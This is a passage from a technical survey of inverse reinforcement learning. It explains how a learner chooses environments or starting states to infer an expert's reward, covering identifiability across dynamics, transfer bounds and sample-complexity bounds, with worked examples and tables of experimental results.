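|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | more than 5 |
| Greedy rule | 16 | 0.97 |
| Better of two ways of choosing mazes at random | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy rule | 25 | 0.27 |

The greedy rule needed 16 mazes to reach the accuracy that random choice reached with 25, saving about a third of the demonstrations. The difference at 25 mazes matters more. An estimate that gives 0 to a square worth 1 has an error of 1, so a learner with an error of 0.97 can barely distinguish the small rewards from zero, while one with an error of 0.27 can. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because the learner had nothing more to learn from typical random mazes.

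The results also depend on how the learner picks one estimate from the consistent set. Amin and Singh's method favours rewards that make the expert's actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin, and penalises large rewards. All the methods with several mazes used the same penalty, so the differences between them come from the mazes. But the learner also assumed that no reward exceeds 10, which was the highest true reward. This probably helped it find the right scale, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

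The result for full policies doesn't carry over directly to single runs. A run includes no actions for the squares it misses, so the set of rewards consistent with it is a union of regions, one for each way of filling in the missing actions. Amin and Singh filled in these actions arbitrarily when they estimated volumes for single runs, which keeps the calculation manageable but can produce a region that leaves out the true reward.

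### Choosing the environment with the most at stake

Reducing volume can waste demonstrations on ambiguity that makes no difference to what the learner should do. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead choose environments by regret, which is the value lost by acting without knowing the true reward. Their learner assigns a probability to each possible reward and updates these probabilities after each demonstration. For every available environment, it finds the policy with the smallest average loss under these probabilities. It then asks the expert for a demonstration in the environment where this minimum loss is largest.

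Suppose the learner thinks that a reward for the coin and a reward for the right end are equally likely. With the coin on cell 5, one policy is best for both, so the regret is zero. With the coin on cell 1 and the start on cell 3, the learner loses 8.1 if it goes the wrong way, which happens half the time, so the regret is 4.05. The rule therefore selects the second environment. Uncertainty about a constant added to every reward does not increase the regret.

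Positive regret in an environment means that no single policy is best there for every reward the learner still considers possible, so watching a perfect expert in that environment must rule out at least one of those rewards. If the regret is zero in every environment in the set, the learner can stop. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that optimising the average of the remaining rewards then gives optimal behaviour in all of those environments. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so the best policy for the average reward also has the smallest average loss. If that loss is zero, the policy loses nothing under any of the remaining rewards. The result gives no upper bound on how many demonstrations the learner needs to reach this point. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) does give such a guarantee, with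 a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments.

The amount of computation depends on the environment set. If the learner can choose the dynamics of each state separately, it can search for the environment with the highest regret by repeatedly updating the state values, much as in ordinary planning. Otherwise, for each environment, it has to find the best policy under every candidate reward and under its current best guess of the reward.

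That takes a lot of computation when the environment is a simulated robot, because finding a policy means training one. In their robot experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues used the separate estimates from each environment seen so far as candidates. They considered five random environments at each choice, so choosing the fifth environment took 25 training runs. A whole experiment with five environments took half a day to a day on one machine.

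Their test compared 50 expert runs in environments chosen by regret with 50 in environments chosen at random and 50 in a single environment. The learner then trained a policy on its estimated reward in ten new environments with different walls, gravity or body shapes. The table gives the results under the true reward, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert. The standard errors are between 2 and 13 points.

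| Task | Chosen by regret | Chosen at random | Single environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with continuous movement | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Across the four tasks, taking demonstrations from randomly chosen environments raised the average score in new environments from 36.5 to 50.5, and choosing the environments by regret raised it to about 57. In the 20 environments from which the demonstrations could come, each change added about 14 points. Choosing by regret helped in the continuous maze and in Swimmer but not clearly in the other two tasks. In Swimmer, copying the expert's actions scored 130 in the new environments, better than any of these methods.

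Choosing environments by regret saved the most demonstrations in the small mazes with three goal squares described earlier. It revealed all the goals after three mazes, whereas random choice had not done so after eight, even when the experimenters kept the walls from blocking the expert in. This is a single illustrative problem, though, and the mazes seem well suited to the method because the expert always walks to the nearest goal. In the continuous maze, the researchers included an environment in which the agent couldn't move. Choosing by regret avoided it in all five repetitions, whereas random choice could waste demonstrations on it.

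### Entropy and information

Another approach is to choose the environment in which the demonstrator's behaviour would reveal the most about the reward. *AMBER* (Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, 2024) presents an entropy-maximising algorithm of this type, which generates informative environments instead of testing a given list. The paper's analysis and experiments indicate that the algorithm finds such environments efficiently and improves the learned reward.

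Entropy measures how hard something is to predict. If the expert never makes mistakes and has no ties to break, the entropy of the answer is exactly the information it carries about the reward, and choosing the least predictable answer is a sound rule. With a noisy expert, an answer can be unpredictable for reasons that have nothing to do with the reward. The information is then

entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer if the learner knew the reward.

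Suppose the expert is in a jail cell where five actions all do nothing, so it chooses among them at random. The answer has an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, but it gives no information about the reward, because its entropy would be the same if the learner knew the reward. In another state, one of two actions is better, the learner considers each equally likely to be the better one, and the expert picks the better one 90% of the time. The answer has an entropy of only 1 bit, but 0.53 bits of it are information about the reward. A learner that looks only at the entropy of the answer will keep asking about the jail cell, because the entropy is higher there.

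Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this happens in practice. They put a jail cell in a 6×6 grid with three kinds of obstacle, each with an unknown penalty, and tested an earlier rule by Kweon and colleagues that adds up the entropy of the expert's actions along a run. The rule chose the jail cell every time, which yielded no information. Two rules based on expected information gain, the difference described above, found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 trials.

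In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), a designer writes a reward function for each environment instead of giving a demonstration. The algorithm treats each written reward function only as evidence about the true reward. It then proposes the environment in which the designer's next reward function should give the most information. Like the greedy rule, it plans only one question ahead, because planning further would take too much computation.

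### A bound for choosing where the expert starts

Bajgar and colleagues keep the environment fixed and let the learner choose only the expert's starting state. Like questions about single states, this can't distinguish a reward for the coin from a reward for the right end while the coin stays on cell 5.

The learner aims for a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that, given the learner's current beliefs, the policy's value is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner may stop while still unsure about many rewards, as long as that uncertainty doesn't affect the policy. However, the probability depends on the learner's initial beliefs, so the guarantee could fail if those beliefs give the true reward too little weight.

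Bajgar and colleagues consider one rule that maximises information about the reward and another, PAC-EIG, that maximises information about which of the learner's actions are mistakes. Maximising information about the learner's total loss instead can fail. Suppose one action is worth 0 and two others are worth 50 and −100, in an unknown order. The learner takes the safe action and is certain it is losing 50, so there is nothing more to learn about its loss, even though one clear answer from the expert would reveal which action is worth 50.

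PAC-EIG therefore compares the learner's chosen action in each state with every alternative. It records whether the chosen action is at least as good, worse by less than (1 − γ)ε, or worse by at least that much. If no action loses more than (1 − γ)ε, the total loss can't exceed ε, because the discounted losses add up to at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest.

For S states and A actions, Bajgar and colleagues prove that the expected number of answers is at most

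4 ln 3 · A³(A − 1)⁴S² / [δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²].

Here β measures the expert's reliability. It multiplies the action values in a choice rule like the entropy-regularised expert's, so the choices are random at β = 0 and approach optimal ones as β grows.

The proof divides the learner's initial uncertainty by the least information that a well-chosen question can provide. One experiment uses a 10×10 grid with S = 100 states and five actions, with β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1. If the learner hasn't reached the goal, then in at least one state its action must have at least a δ/S = 0.1% chance of being worse than the best action by 0.01 or more. At least one of the four alternative actions must account for at least a quarter of that chance. But an expert with β = 4 chooses an action that is better by 0.01 only about 4% more often than the worse one, so a single answer provides very little information.

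In this example, the proof guarantees only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits per answer, and the initial uncertainty could be as high as 3,170 bits, so the bound is about 9 trillion answers. In the experiment, the learner reached the goal within 50 answers.

Much of the gap comes from worst-case assumptions at each step of the proof. Even for a nearly perfect expert, the bound is 14 billion, although a perfect expert could show the learner a best action in each of the 100 states with 100 answers. The growth rates are also steep:

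| Change | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|
| Twice as many states | 4 times as large |
| Ten actions instead of five | 205 times as large |
| Half the tolerated loss ε | about 4 times as large |
| Half the tolerated failure probability δ | twice as large |

Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight. They suggest replacing S with the number of states the expert can reach within about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which would tighten the bound in large environments. They consider it more important that the bound is finite, so this learner can't get stuck asking about a jail cell forever. The guarantee also applies to whole runs, because a run reveals at least as much as the answer in any one state along it.

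The rule that reached the goal within 50 answers also differed slightly from the one in the theorem, because it gave more weight to states that the learner's policy visits often. The expert in that experiment could start in only two states. Without the weighting, the rule did about as well as the rule that targets the reward and ActiveVaR, an older rule by Brown and colleagues. On an 8×8 grid where the expert could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched both information rules.

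ActiveVaR queries the state from which the learner could lose the most, at a chosen level of confidence. Bajgar and colleagues construct a case in which this is a bad choice. In one state, the expert chooses between rewards of 2 and −2, then moves to a second state with a choice between 10 and −10. The learner doesn't know which action is which in either state. With γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 11 from the first state and 10 from the second, so ActiveVaR queries the first. If the learner is equally likely to start in either state, this query reduces its expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas querying the second would have reduced it to 1.

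Computing the rules takes little time compared with updating the learner's beliefs. After each answer, Bajgar and colleagues draw new samples of the reward from scratch. On a single processor thread, this takes about 5 seconds for the grid with the jail cell and 5 minutes for the 10×10 grid. At that rate, a full experiment of 150 answers on the larger grid takes about 12 hours.

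## Noisy demonstrations and the dimension of the reward

Most guarantees for choosing environments assume an expert who always takes the best action. But if the expert's mistakes follow a rule the learner knows, the learner can use them to infer how strong the expert's preferences are, as in logistic comparisons.

The entropy-regularised expert follows such a rule. It maximises its reward plus a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, and as a result it takes action *a* in state *s* with probability

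π(*a*|*s*) = e^(β(Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*))).

Here Q(*s*, *a*) is the long-run value of taking action *a*, V(*s*) is the value of being in state *s*, and β is the expert's reliability. The ratio of two actions' probabilities is therefore e raised to β times the difference in their values. If β = 1 and an expert goes right four times as often as left, the value of going right must be ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than the value of going left.

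This works only if the expert makes mistakes often enough for the learner to count them. If going right is worth 10 more, the expert goes left about once in 22,000 choices, and a few hundred observations show only that right is better.

A learner that knows the expert's full policy can work backwards to the reward. The value Q(*s*, *a*) is the reward for the action plus γ times the average value of the next state. Putting this into the formula and rearranging gives

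*r*(*s*, *a*) = (1/β) ln π(*a*|*s*) + V(*s*) − γ · (average V of the next state).

The policy determines the first term, but the learner doesn't know V, and every choice of V explains the policy equally well. This is the shaping ambiguity again. The corridor's five cells, with the coin on cell 5, give 15 combinations of cell and action, and so 15 unknown rewards. The policy fixes all but five numbers, the value of V at each cell.

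### Two sets of dynamics

A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics supplies another expression for the same *r*, with its own unknown state values. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for every state and action, with two unknown values per state. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of this system, its number of independent equations, is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank can't be higher, because a constant always remains undetermined. Cao and colleagues had already found an equivalent condition, but it was hard to check in practice.

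For example, one expert in the corridor could use the normal buttons and another the swapped ones. Any two rewards that fit both experts differ by shaping under each set of controls, perhaps with different potentials.

1. Pressing "stay" does the same thing in both corridors, so the two potentials must be equal on every cell.
2. Pressing "left" on cell 3 leads to cell 2 in one corridor and cell 4 in the other, so cells 2 and 4 must have the same potential.
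3. Pressing "left" on cell 1 leads to cell 1 or cell 2, so these must have the same potential too.
4. Repeating this for the other cells shows that all five potentials are equal, and a constant potential changes every reward by the same amount.

Because there are ten unknown values and the rank is nine, the two policies determine all 15 rewards up to a constant. But the coin is on cell 5 in both corridors, so we still can't tell from the policies whether the reward is for the coin or for the right end.

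Demonstrations from two experts in the same environment can also identify the reward if one expert discounts the future more heavily than the other and the available actions lead to sufficiently different next states. The five-cell corridor meets the second condition.

Rolland and colleagues prove that some ambiguity about the reward remains, however many experts are observed, when the environment has an exogenous variable. Such a variable evolves independently of the expert's actions, like the weather or a stock price. In the 25-state version of the corridor, the coin's position is exogenous because the expert can't move it. A bonus for every step on which the coin lies on cell 2, wherever the expert stands, never affects the expert's choices, so demonstrations can't reveal it. Missing this bonus could matter in a new environment where the expert can carry the coin.

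### Dynamics that barely differ

The rank condition either holds or fails, and it can hold even when the two environments are almost the same. Suppose the second expert's buttons in the corridor swap with probability only 0.001 at each press. The argument above still works, because any difference between the next states is enough. But a potential equal to the cell number now distorts the reward for pressing "left" on an inner cell by only 0.0018 in the second corridor, so the learner would need a very large number of runs to detect the effect on the expert's choices. Making the swaps ten times rarer multiplies that number by about 100.

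*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which this leads to the worst possible guess. There are two states, 0 and 1, and the expert gets a reward of 1 for every step in state 1. In one environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does. In the other, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it slightly. The rank condition holds no matter how small that increase is.

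The expert's actions hardly matter in either environment, so it chooses almost at random, as would an expert who wanted to avoid state 1. A learner that infers this opposite reward explains the behavior in both environments almost perfectly. But in a new environment where actions do matter, it loses about 4.8, compared with the total of 10 collected by an expert who is always in state 1.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank condition with an angle. The shaping changes that an environment allows form a linear subspace of the space of all rewards. The subspaces of two environments always share the line of constant rewards, so the smallest angle between them is zero. The next smallest, called the second principal angle, measures how close the subspaces come to sharing another direction, and it is zero exactly when the rank condition fails.

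With finite data, the learner knows only that the reward lies in a thin strip around each region. Strips that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small area, and strips that are nearly parallel overlap in a long one. If both experts lose at most ε̂ under the learned reward, the learner's loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / (*c* · sin²(θ/2)),

where θ is the second principal angle and *c* doesn't depend on it. The factor 1/sin²(θ/2) is 4 for an angle of 60 degrees and 365 for an angle of 6 degrees.

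The constant *c* can be tiny. With two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and β = 1, two of the factors in 1/*c* multiply to 2¹² · e²⁰, or about 2 × 10¹². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that the bound tends to be large and describe it as a worst case. In their simulations, two experts crossed a grid, each with wind from a different direction, and the learner was given between 1,000 and 1,000,000 runs of each. Stronger wind made the angle larger, and the learned reward then transferred better to a grid with a third wind direction and to one with rearranged controls.

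One expert can be enough if the new environment is close to the old one. In that case the *largest* principal angle matters, because every direction that affects behaviour in the new environment must be close to one that the demonstrations revealed.

### How much each environment reveals

A learner needs more than the angles between pairs of environments to decide which of 1,000 environments to try next. Villin and colleagues solve this problem for an entropy-regularised expert with known reliability. The reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features, with unknown weights θ. In each of *n* rounds, the learner chooses an environment from a fixed set and sees *m* runs there. It aims to minimise its largest loss over the set.

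For each environment, the learner can calculate an information matrix, which measures how strongly the expert's behaviour there responds to small changes in the weights. If the dynamics are deterministic, the matrix is β times the covariance of the feature totals across the expert's runs. An environment is informative about a weight if the expert's choices make the corresponding feature's total vary from run to run.

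A simplified corridor shows what the matrix contains. The expert makes one choice, with β = 1, and values the coin at *a* = 1 and the right end at *b* = 0. In environment A, the coin is at the right end, and the expert chooses between going there and standing on an empty cell. In environment B, the coin is at the left end, and the expert chooses between the two ends. In both, the expert chooses the coin 73% of the time.

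| | Information about *a* + *b* | Information about *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|
| A: coin at the right end | 0.197 | 0 |
| B: coin at the left end | 0 | 0.197 |

The figure 0.197 is 0.73 × 0.27, the variance of a choice that goes one way 73% of the time. An expert who valued the coin at 5 would choose it 99.3% of the time, and the information would drop to 0.0066.

The directions with positive information form the environment's identifiable subspace, which for A is spanned by *a* + *b*. The amount of information depends on the expert's reward, but the identifiable subspace does not, so the learner can find this subspace from the dynamics before seeing any demonstration. The subspaces of all available environments span a joint subspace of dimension *d*_U, which is 2 in this example. If the environments are alike, *d*_U can be much smaller than the number of features.

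Information from separate rounds adds up. After 100 rounds in A and one in B, the learner has 19.7 units of information about *a* + *b* and 0.197 about *a* − *b*. The plausible weights then form an ellipse that is ten times as long in the second direction as in the first, because the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the information. In more dimensions, this is a confidence ellipsoid. Villin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid whose squared radius is about

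40 *d*⋆ ln(3β*d*⋆*km*/δ) / *m*

after *k* rounds, once the learner has enough information in every direction. The effective dimension *d*⋆ is *d*_U multiplied by the largest ratio of noise to information in the expert's feature totals. It equals *d*_U/β if the dynamics are deterministic, and random transitions can make it larger.

### Why the error falls like 1/*n*

Much of this proof comes from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 paper on fast rates, which treats a single fixed environment. Older results bounded a learner's error by a multiple of 1/√*n* after *n* runs. The 2026 paper proves a rate of 1/*n* for the squared error in the weights, measured by how much each error affects behaviour. With 10,000 runs, 1/√*n* is 0.01 and 1/*n* is 0.0001.

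The learner chooses weights that minimise a loss, which is the best value available under those weights minus the value of the expert's runs. Near its minimum, the loss curves upwards like a bowl, and the proof uses this curvature in three steps:

1. Finite data replace the expert's true average features with a sample average. This tilts the bowl slightly but doesn't change its shape.
2. Close to the true weights, the curvature stays within a constant factor of its value at the minimum. A slight tilt can therefore move the minimum only a short distance, in proportion to the tilt.
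3. The tilt shrinks like 1/√*n*. The rise in the loss, like the squared distance, therefore shrinks like 1/*n*.

The middle step relies on a property called pseudo-self-concordance, which limits how fast the curvature can change as the weights move. The argument fails if the estimate starts too far from the true weights, where the curvature may be close to zero, so the theorem requires a minimum number of runs. Villin and colleagues extend the theorem to environments that the learner chooses one at a time, using earlier data.

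The 2026 paper also proves a lower bound for deterministic dynamics. For any method, some rewards give a squared error of at least order *d*/(β*n*) with probability one half, even if the learner already knows the reward approximately. This matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. For random dynamics, it is unknown whether any method is both statistically optimal and fast to compute.

### Choosing the environment with the most left to learn

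A small error in the weights causes a large loss in an environment if behaviour there depends strongly on the direction of the error. Villin and colleagues measure this by an environment's information gain, which is the largest ratio, over all identifiable directions, of the information that environment provides to the information already collected. They prove that the loss in an environment is at most its information gain times the squared radius of the ellipsoid.

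In the example, after 100 rounds in A and one in B, the gain of A is 1/100 and the gain of B is 1. The rule chooses the environment with the largest gain, so it keeps choosing B until B has also had about 100 rounds, and then alternates between the two.

The amount of information depends on the reward, so the learner first visits every environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. After this warm-up, the proof that all the gains become small is similar to the volume argument for the ellipsoid algorithm. Choosing an environment with gain *g* shrinks the squared volume of the confidence ellipsoid by a factor of at least 1 + *g*. But no direction can receive more than a fixed amount of information per round, so the logarithm of the squared volume can fall by at most about *d*_U ln *k* in *k* rounds. The average gain of the chosen environments is therefore at most about *d*_U ln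 *k*/*k*. The gains never increase, and the rule always picks the largest, so every other environment's gain satisfies the same bound up to a constant.

Multiplying the gain by the squared radius gives the main theorem. If the warm-up takes at most half of the rounds, the worst loss over the whole environment set is of order

*d*⋆ · *d*_U / (*nm*),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem also limits the number of runs per round to β*d*⋆L², where L is the length of a run. With 20 identifiable directions, deterministic dynamics and 100 steps, the limit is 200,000 runs, so an experimenter who finds it expensive to change the environment can collect large batches.

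With deterministic dynamics, the bound is *d*_U²/(β*nm*), which has one more factor of *d*_U than the lower bound for a single environment. The extra factor may come from the proof, which multiplies the gain in the worst direction by the total error in all directions.

### Whether the number of environments still matters

If the learner continues with round-robin, it has visited each environment about *k*/|P| times after *k* rounds, where |P| is the number of environments. Each environment's gain is then at most about |P|/*k*, and the loss is of order *d*⋆|P|/(*nm*). For 1,000 environments and *d*_U = 20, this is 50 times the bound for the information rule. With *d*⋆ = 1 and one run per round, the main terms fall to 0.01 after 100,000 runs with round-robin and 2,000 with the information rule.

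The difference is large when most environments are redundant. If 999 corridors are like A and only one is like B, round-robin takes 20,000 rounds to collect 20 runs in B. Once under way, the information rule selects B every other round and needs about 40 rounds.

The factor of 50 compares only growth rates, however. The bound proved for the information rule has an extra factor of e⁴, or about 55, and a further logarithm. For 1,000 environments and *d*_U = 20, these more than cancel the advantage, so the theorem doesn't show that the information rule beats round-robin here. It shows this only for much larger environment sets.

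The warm-up also depends on the number of environments. Villin and colleagues bound its length by |P| times the number of full sweeps through the set that the learner needs to collect enough information in every direction, so the bound is at least |P|. If all the environments are informative, a larger set needs fewer sweeps. But if only one corridor in the set is like B, adding copies of A doesn't reduce the number of sweeps, and the bound grows in proportion to |P|. Only the rate at which the loss falls after the warm-up is therefore independent of the number of environments.

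The warm-up bound is also very large. It grows with the square of βL(L + 1), a limit on how fast the curvature can change. In Villin and colleagues' experiments, β is 20 and L is 100, so βL(L + 1) is 202,000. Even with only 20 identifiable directions, δ = 0.05 and deterministic dynamics, the learner would need about 9 × 10¹³ units of information in every direction, and a single round adds at most 200,000. The warm-up would therefore take over 400 million rounds, compared with the 100 rounds in the experiments.

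The learner can instead choose all the environments in advance, as if the expert had no preferences. Villin and colleagues prove a warm-up bound for this method in which |P| doesn't appear explicitly, but the bound contains the factor e^(2βL(L+1)), which is e^(404,000) in the same experiments. Nothing suggests that a learner needs anything like this. The learner can tell from the identifiable subspaces alone that 999 of the corridors are redundant, so the dependence on |P| is probably a weakness of the proof rather than of the method.

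### What no available environment shows

If all the environments are copies of A, an estimate that starts at zero and moves only in directions the data constrain ends up near *a* = *b* = 0.5 instead of the true *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. This error makes no difference in A, but in B the learner chooses the coin half the time instead of 73% of the time and loses about 0.12 compared with the expert, counting the bonus for unpredictability. More runs in A wouldn't reduce this loss.

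Villin and colleagues call this the transfer bias. For any new environment, their bound on the loss has two parts:

*d*⋆ · *d*_U / (*nm*) + *g*⊥ · *B*².

The first part shrinks with more demonstrations. In the second part, the bias, *g*⊥ is the information that the new environment has about directions outside the joint identifiable subspace, and *B* is the maximum length of the weight vector. If the new environment depends only on directions that the set covers, *g*⊥ is zero and the bias disappears. Otherwise, only changing the set of environments can reduce the bias. A mistaken model of the expert adds a separate error that more data can't remove either.

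A learner can calculate which directions a set covers before collecting any data. It can do the same for a new environment, and so find out in advance whether a transfer bias is possible, but only if it knows that environment's dynamics.

### Random environments and mazes

Villin and colleagues tested the rule in random environments with 20 states, five actions and ten sets of dynamics to choose from. The learner saw 100 runs, one at a time. They built "uniform" environment sets, in which every environment was about equally different from the others, and "uneven" sets, in which some environments were close together and some isolated. They measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions, multiplied by 100.

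| How the learner chose environments | Uniform set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain from the first round | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Round-robin for a third of the rounds, then information gain | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Regret rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One random environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| No reward, copying the expert from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

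The choice of environment mattered only in the uneven sets, where the information rule favoured the isolated environment and those that shared the most with the rest. In the uniform sets, the rule chose each environment about equally often, much like round-robin. When all the environments in a set revealed the same information, every method did about equally well. All the losses in the table are small compared with the reward of up to about 17 that a 100-step run can collect in these tasks.

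The second principal angle did not predict which sets were best for transfer. Averaged over pairs, it was 0.03 radians (about 2 degrees) in the uniform sets and 0.57 radians (about 33 degrees) in the uneven ones, yet rewards learned from the uniform sets transferred much better. The guarantee based on this angle is for two experts, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had warned that it may be loose for more than two. Ten environments can together cover directions that no pair of them covers.

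The warm-up never helped. On the uneven sets, using it for a third of the rounds raised the final loss over the available environments by about 15%, and using round-robin in every round roughly tripled that loss.

The other test used sets of 100 mazes on a 7×7 grid. The mazes had different walls but the same three goal cells, where waiting earned unknown rewards. Without a warm-up, the information rule needed 20 runs to reach the worst-case loss that round-robin reached in 100. With a warm-up, it caught up after about 60 runs. The rule also did better than round-robin with sets of 5 and 20 mazes, but choosing all the mazes in advance did worse than round-robin.

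The theorem doesn't explain this success, because its rate for the information rule is better than the rate for round-robin only when there are more environments than identifiable directions. The set has 100 mazes, but a single open maze with 49 cells has at least 196 identifiable directions, since every cell that the expert can reach reveals at least four differences between its five actions. The results suggest that the rule works well under much weaker conditions than the proof requires, at least in small grids.

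About a third of the mazes had walls that blocked every goal, and the rule often chose these. A perfect expert who can't reach any goal is indifferent between actions, so its behaviour would reveal nothing. The entropy-regularised expert instead wanders at random if the rest of the maze is open, which shows that all the cells it can reach are equally rewarding. One run therefore provides evidence about dozens of cells. This depends heavily on the model of the expert, because a person with no way to the goal might well stop moving, and the learner would conclude that the person liked that cell.

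The learner must also know the exact dynamics of every environment in the set. After each round, it finds the best policy for its current reward estimate in each environment. This takes very little time in a 7×7 maze, and choosing the next maze adds little more because the rule reuses the same policies. Villin and colleagues experiment only on problems small enough to solve exactly.

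## Unknown dynamics and very large state spaces

The bounds so far assume that the learner knows what every action does in every environment. A learner without that knowledge can misread the expert's choices. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of an expert who prefers a treasure to a carrot but recommends the path to the carrot because the treasure is very hard to reach. Suppose the carrot is worth 4 and easy to reach, while the path to the treasure succeeds 30% of the time. A learner that thinks both paths always work infers that the treasure is worth at most 4. A learner that knows the true success rate infers a limit of 4/0.3, or about 13.3, and one that estimates the rate at 25% after a few failed attempts infers a limit of 16. Errors in the estimated dynamics therefore cause errors in the consistent set, which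 is the set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour.

### A lower bound for identifying one reward

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how long a run the learner must observe to find a reward that reproduces the expert's policy. Their construction has *n* states and two actions. The expert's action always leads to a completely random state. The other action is slightly biased towards some states, and there are at least *n* possible biases. Each bias has its own reward, which makes the expert's action best under that bias and no other. To find a suitable reward, the learner must work out which bias is present.

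With 1,000 states there are about 10 bits to learn, and one step of the run provides at most about 0.005 bits. By Fano's inequality, a learner that sees fewer than about 800 steps is wrong at least half the time if all the biases are equally likely. In general, this threshold grows like *n* log *n*.

The number is larger if the expert's action is only slightly better than the alternative. For an experiment with seven states, this version of the bound is about 370 steps. Komanduru and Honorio tested five algorithms there, and all of them failed more than half the time when the number of samples was near or below the bound. But the bound is for picking one reward from a finite list. It doesn't depend on how accurate the reward must be, and it doesn't cover how many samples it takes to find the whole set of consistent rewards.

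### What it means to estimate the whole set

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer that question for a learner with a simulator. For any state, action and step the learner chooses, the simulator returns one random next state and the expert's action in the chosen state. A run lasts H steps, without discounting. The reward lies between −1 and 1 and may depend on the state, action and step.

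The learner estimates the dynamics and the expert's policy from its samples, then takes the set of rewards consistent with these estimates. Metelli and colleagues compare this set with the true one by defining the distance between two rewards as their largest difference at any state, action and step. For each reward in either set, they find the nearest reward in the other set, and the distance between the sets is the largest of these gaps. In the treasure example, the true set allows values up to 13.3 and the estimated set allows values up to 16, so the distance is 2.7. The distance can be large because the estimated set leaves out possible rewards or because it includes impossible ones.

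An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if, in every environment and for every expert policy, the distance between the two sets is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Such an algorithm also bounds suboptimality, but the bound is of order Hε because small reward errors can add up over a run.

This definition works only because the reward may depend on the action. Suppose one button leads to a coin with probability 0.501 and another with probability 0.5, and the expert always presses the first. If the learner estimates the first probability as 0.499 and allows only rewards for states, it must conclude that the expert doesn't want the coin, and no reward in its set is close to the true one. If rewards can also depend on actions, the learner can keep the reward for the coin and add a tiny one for pressing the first button. Restricting rewards to states removes the shaping ambiguity, but it makes the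 consistent set unstable when the dynamics are uncertain.

### How many samples the whole set needs

Metelli and colleagues prove that for every PAC algorithm there is some environment and expert for which the average number of samples is at least

(1/1024) · (H³SA/ε²) · (½ ln(1/δ) + S/5).

The theorem's lower bound is usually written Ω((H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S)), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in a run, and Ω marks a lower bound up to constants. The theorem requires at least 9 states, 2 actions and 12 steps, and a δ of at most 1/32.

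For 25 states, three actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 430,000 samples, or about 285 for each of the 1,500 combinations of state, action and step. The bound is for the hardest problem of this size. The corridor also has 25 states and three actions, but its actions have deterministic outcomes, so a learner that knew this would need only one sample per combination.

In the example, the last bracket contains a confidence term of 2.3 and a term of 5 for the number of states, so reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the bound by only about a third. With 100 states instead of 25, the bound is 5.2 million samples, about 12 times as many. In large problems, doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the bound.

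Two kinds of hard environment produce the two terms. For the confidence term, every action in some state leads to either a good or a bad state, where the system stays for the rest of the run. The two outcomes are equally likely for every action except one, which is slightly more likely to lead to the good state and which the expert doesn't take. If the good state is rewarding, the expert's choice makes sense only if that action has a small penalty, so the learner has to find out which action it is.

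Because the good state lasts for up to H steps, a difference of about ε/H in the probability of reaching it changes the reward for that action by about ε. Detecting this difference takes on the order of (H/ε)² tries, or 40,000 in the example if we ignore the small constant in the theorem. The learner needs that many tries for each of the A actions in each of the S states at each of the H steps, which gives H³SA/ε². If the dynamics are the same at every step, the learner can pool samples across steps, and H³ becomes H².

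The term with S comes from problems in which each action leads to one of many next states. Every action except the expert's makes about half of those states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with S, so identifying one takes a number of bits proportional to S. As in the counting arguments for hypotheses, each sample provides only a small fraction of a bit. The learner can't ignore the pattern, because the consistent set includes rewards that make exactly the more likely states valuable.

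Metelli and colleagues prove that a simple algorithm matches the lower bound on samples up to constant and logarithmic factors. In each round, it samples every combination of state, action and step once, updates its estimates, and bounds the remaining error in each. It stops when every bound is below ε. A learner with a simulator can therefore save at most constant and logarithmic factors in the worst case by choosing its samples more cleverly.

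But those factors can be enormous. For the example with 25 states, the upper bound is about 160 billion samples, 380,000 times the lower bound. The theorems establish how the required number of samples grows, but they are of very little use for estimating how many samples a particular problem needs.

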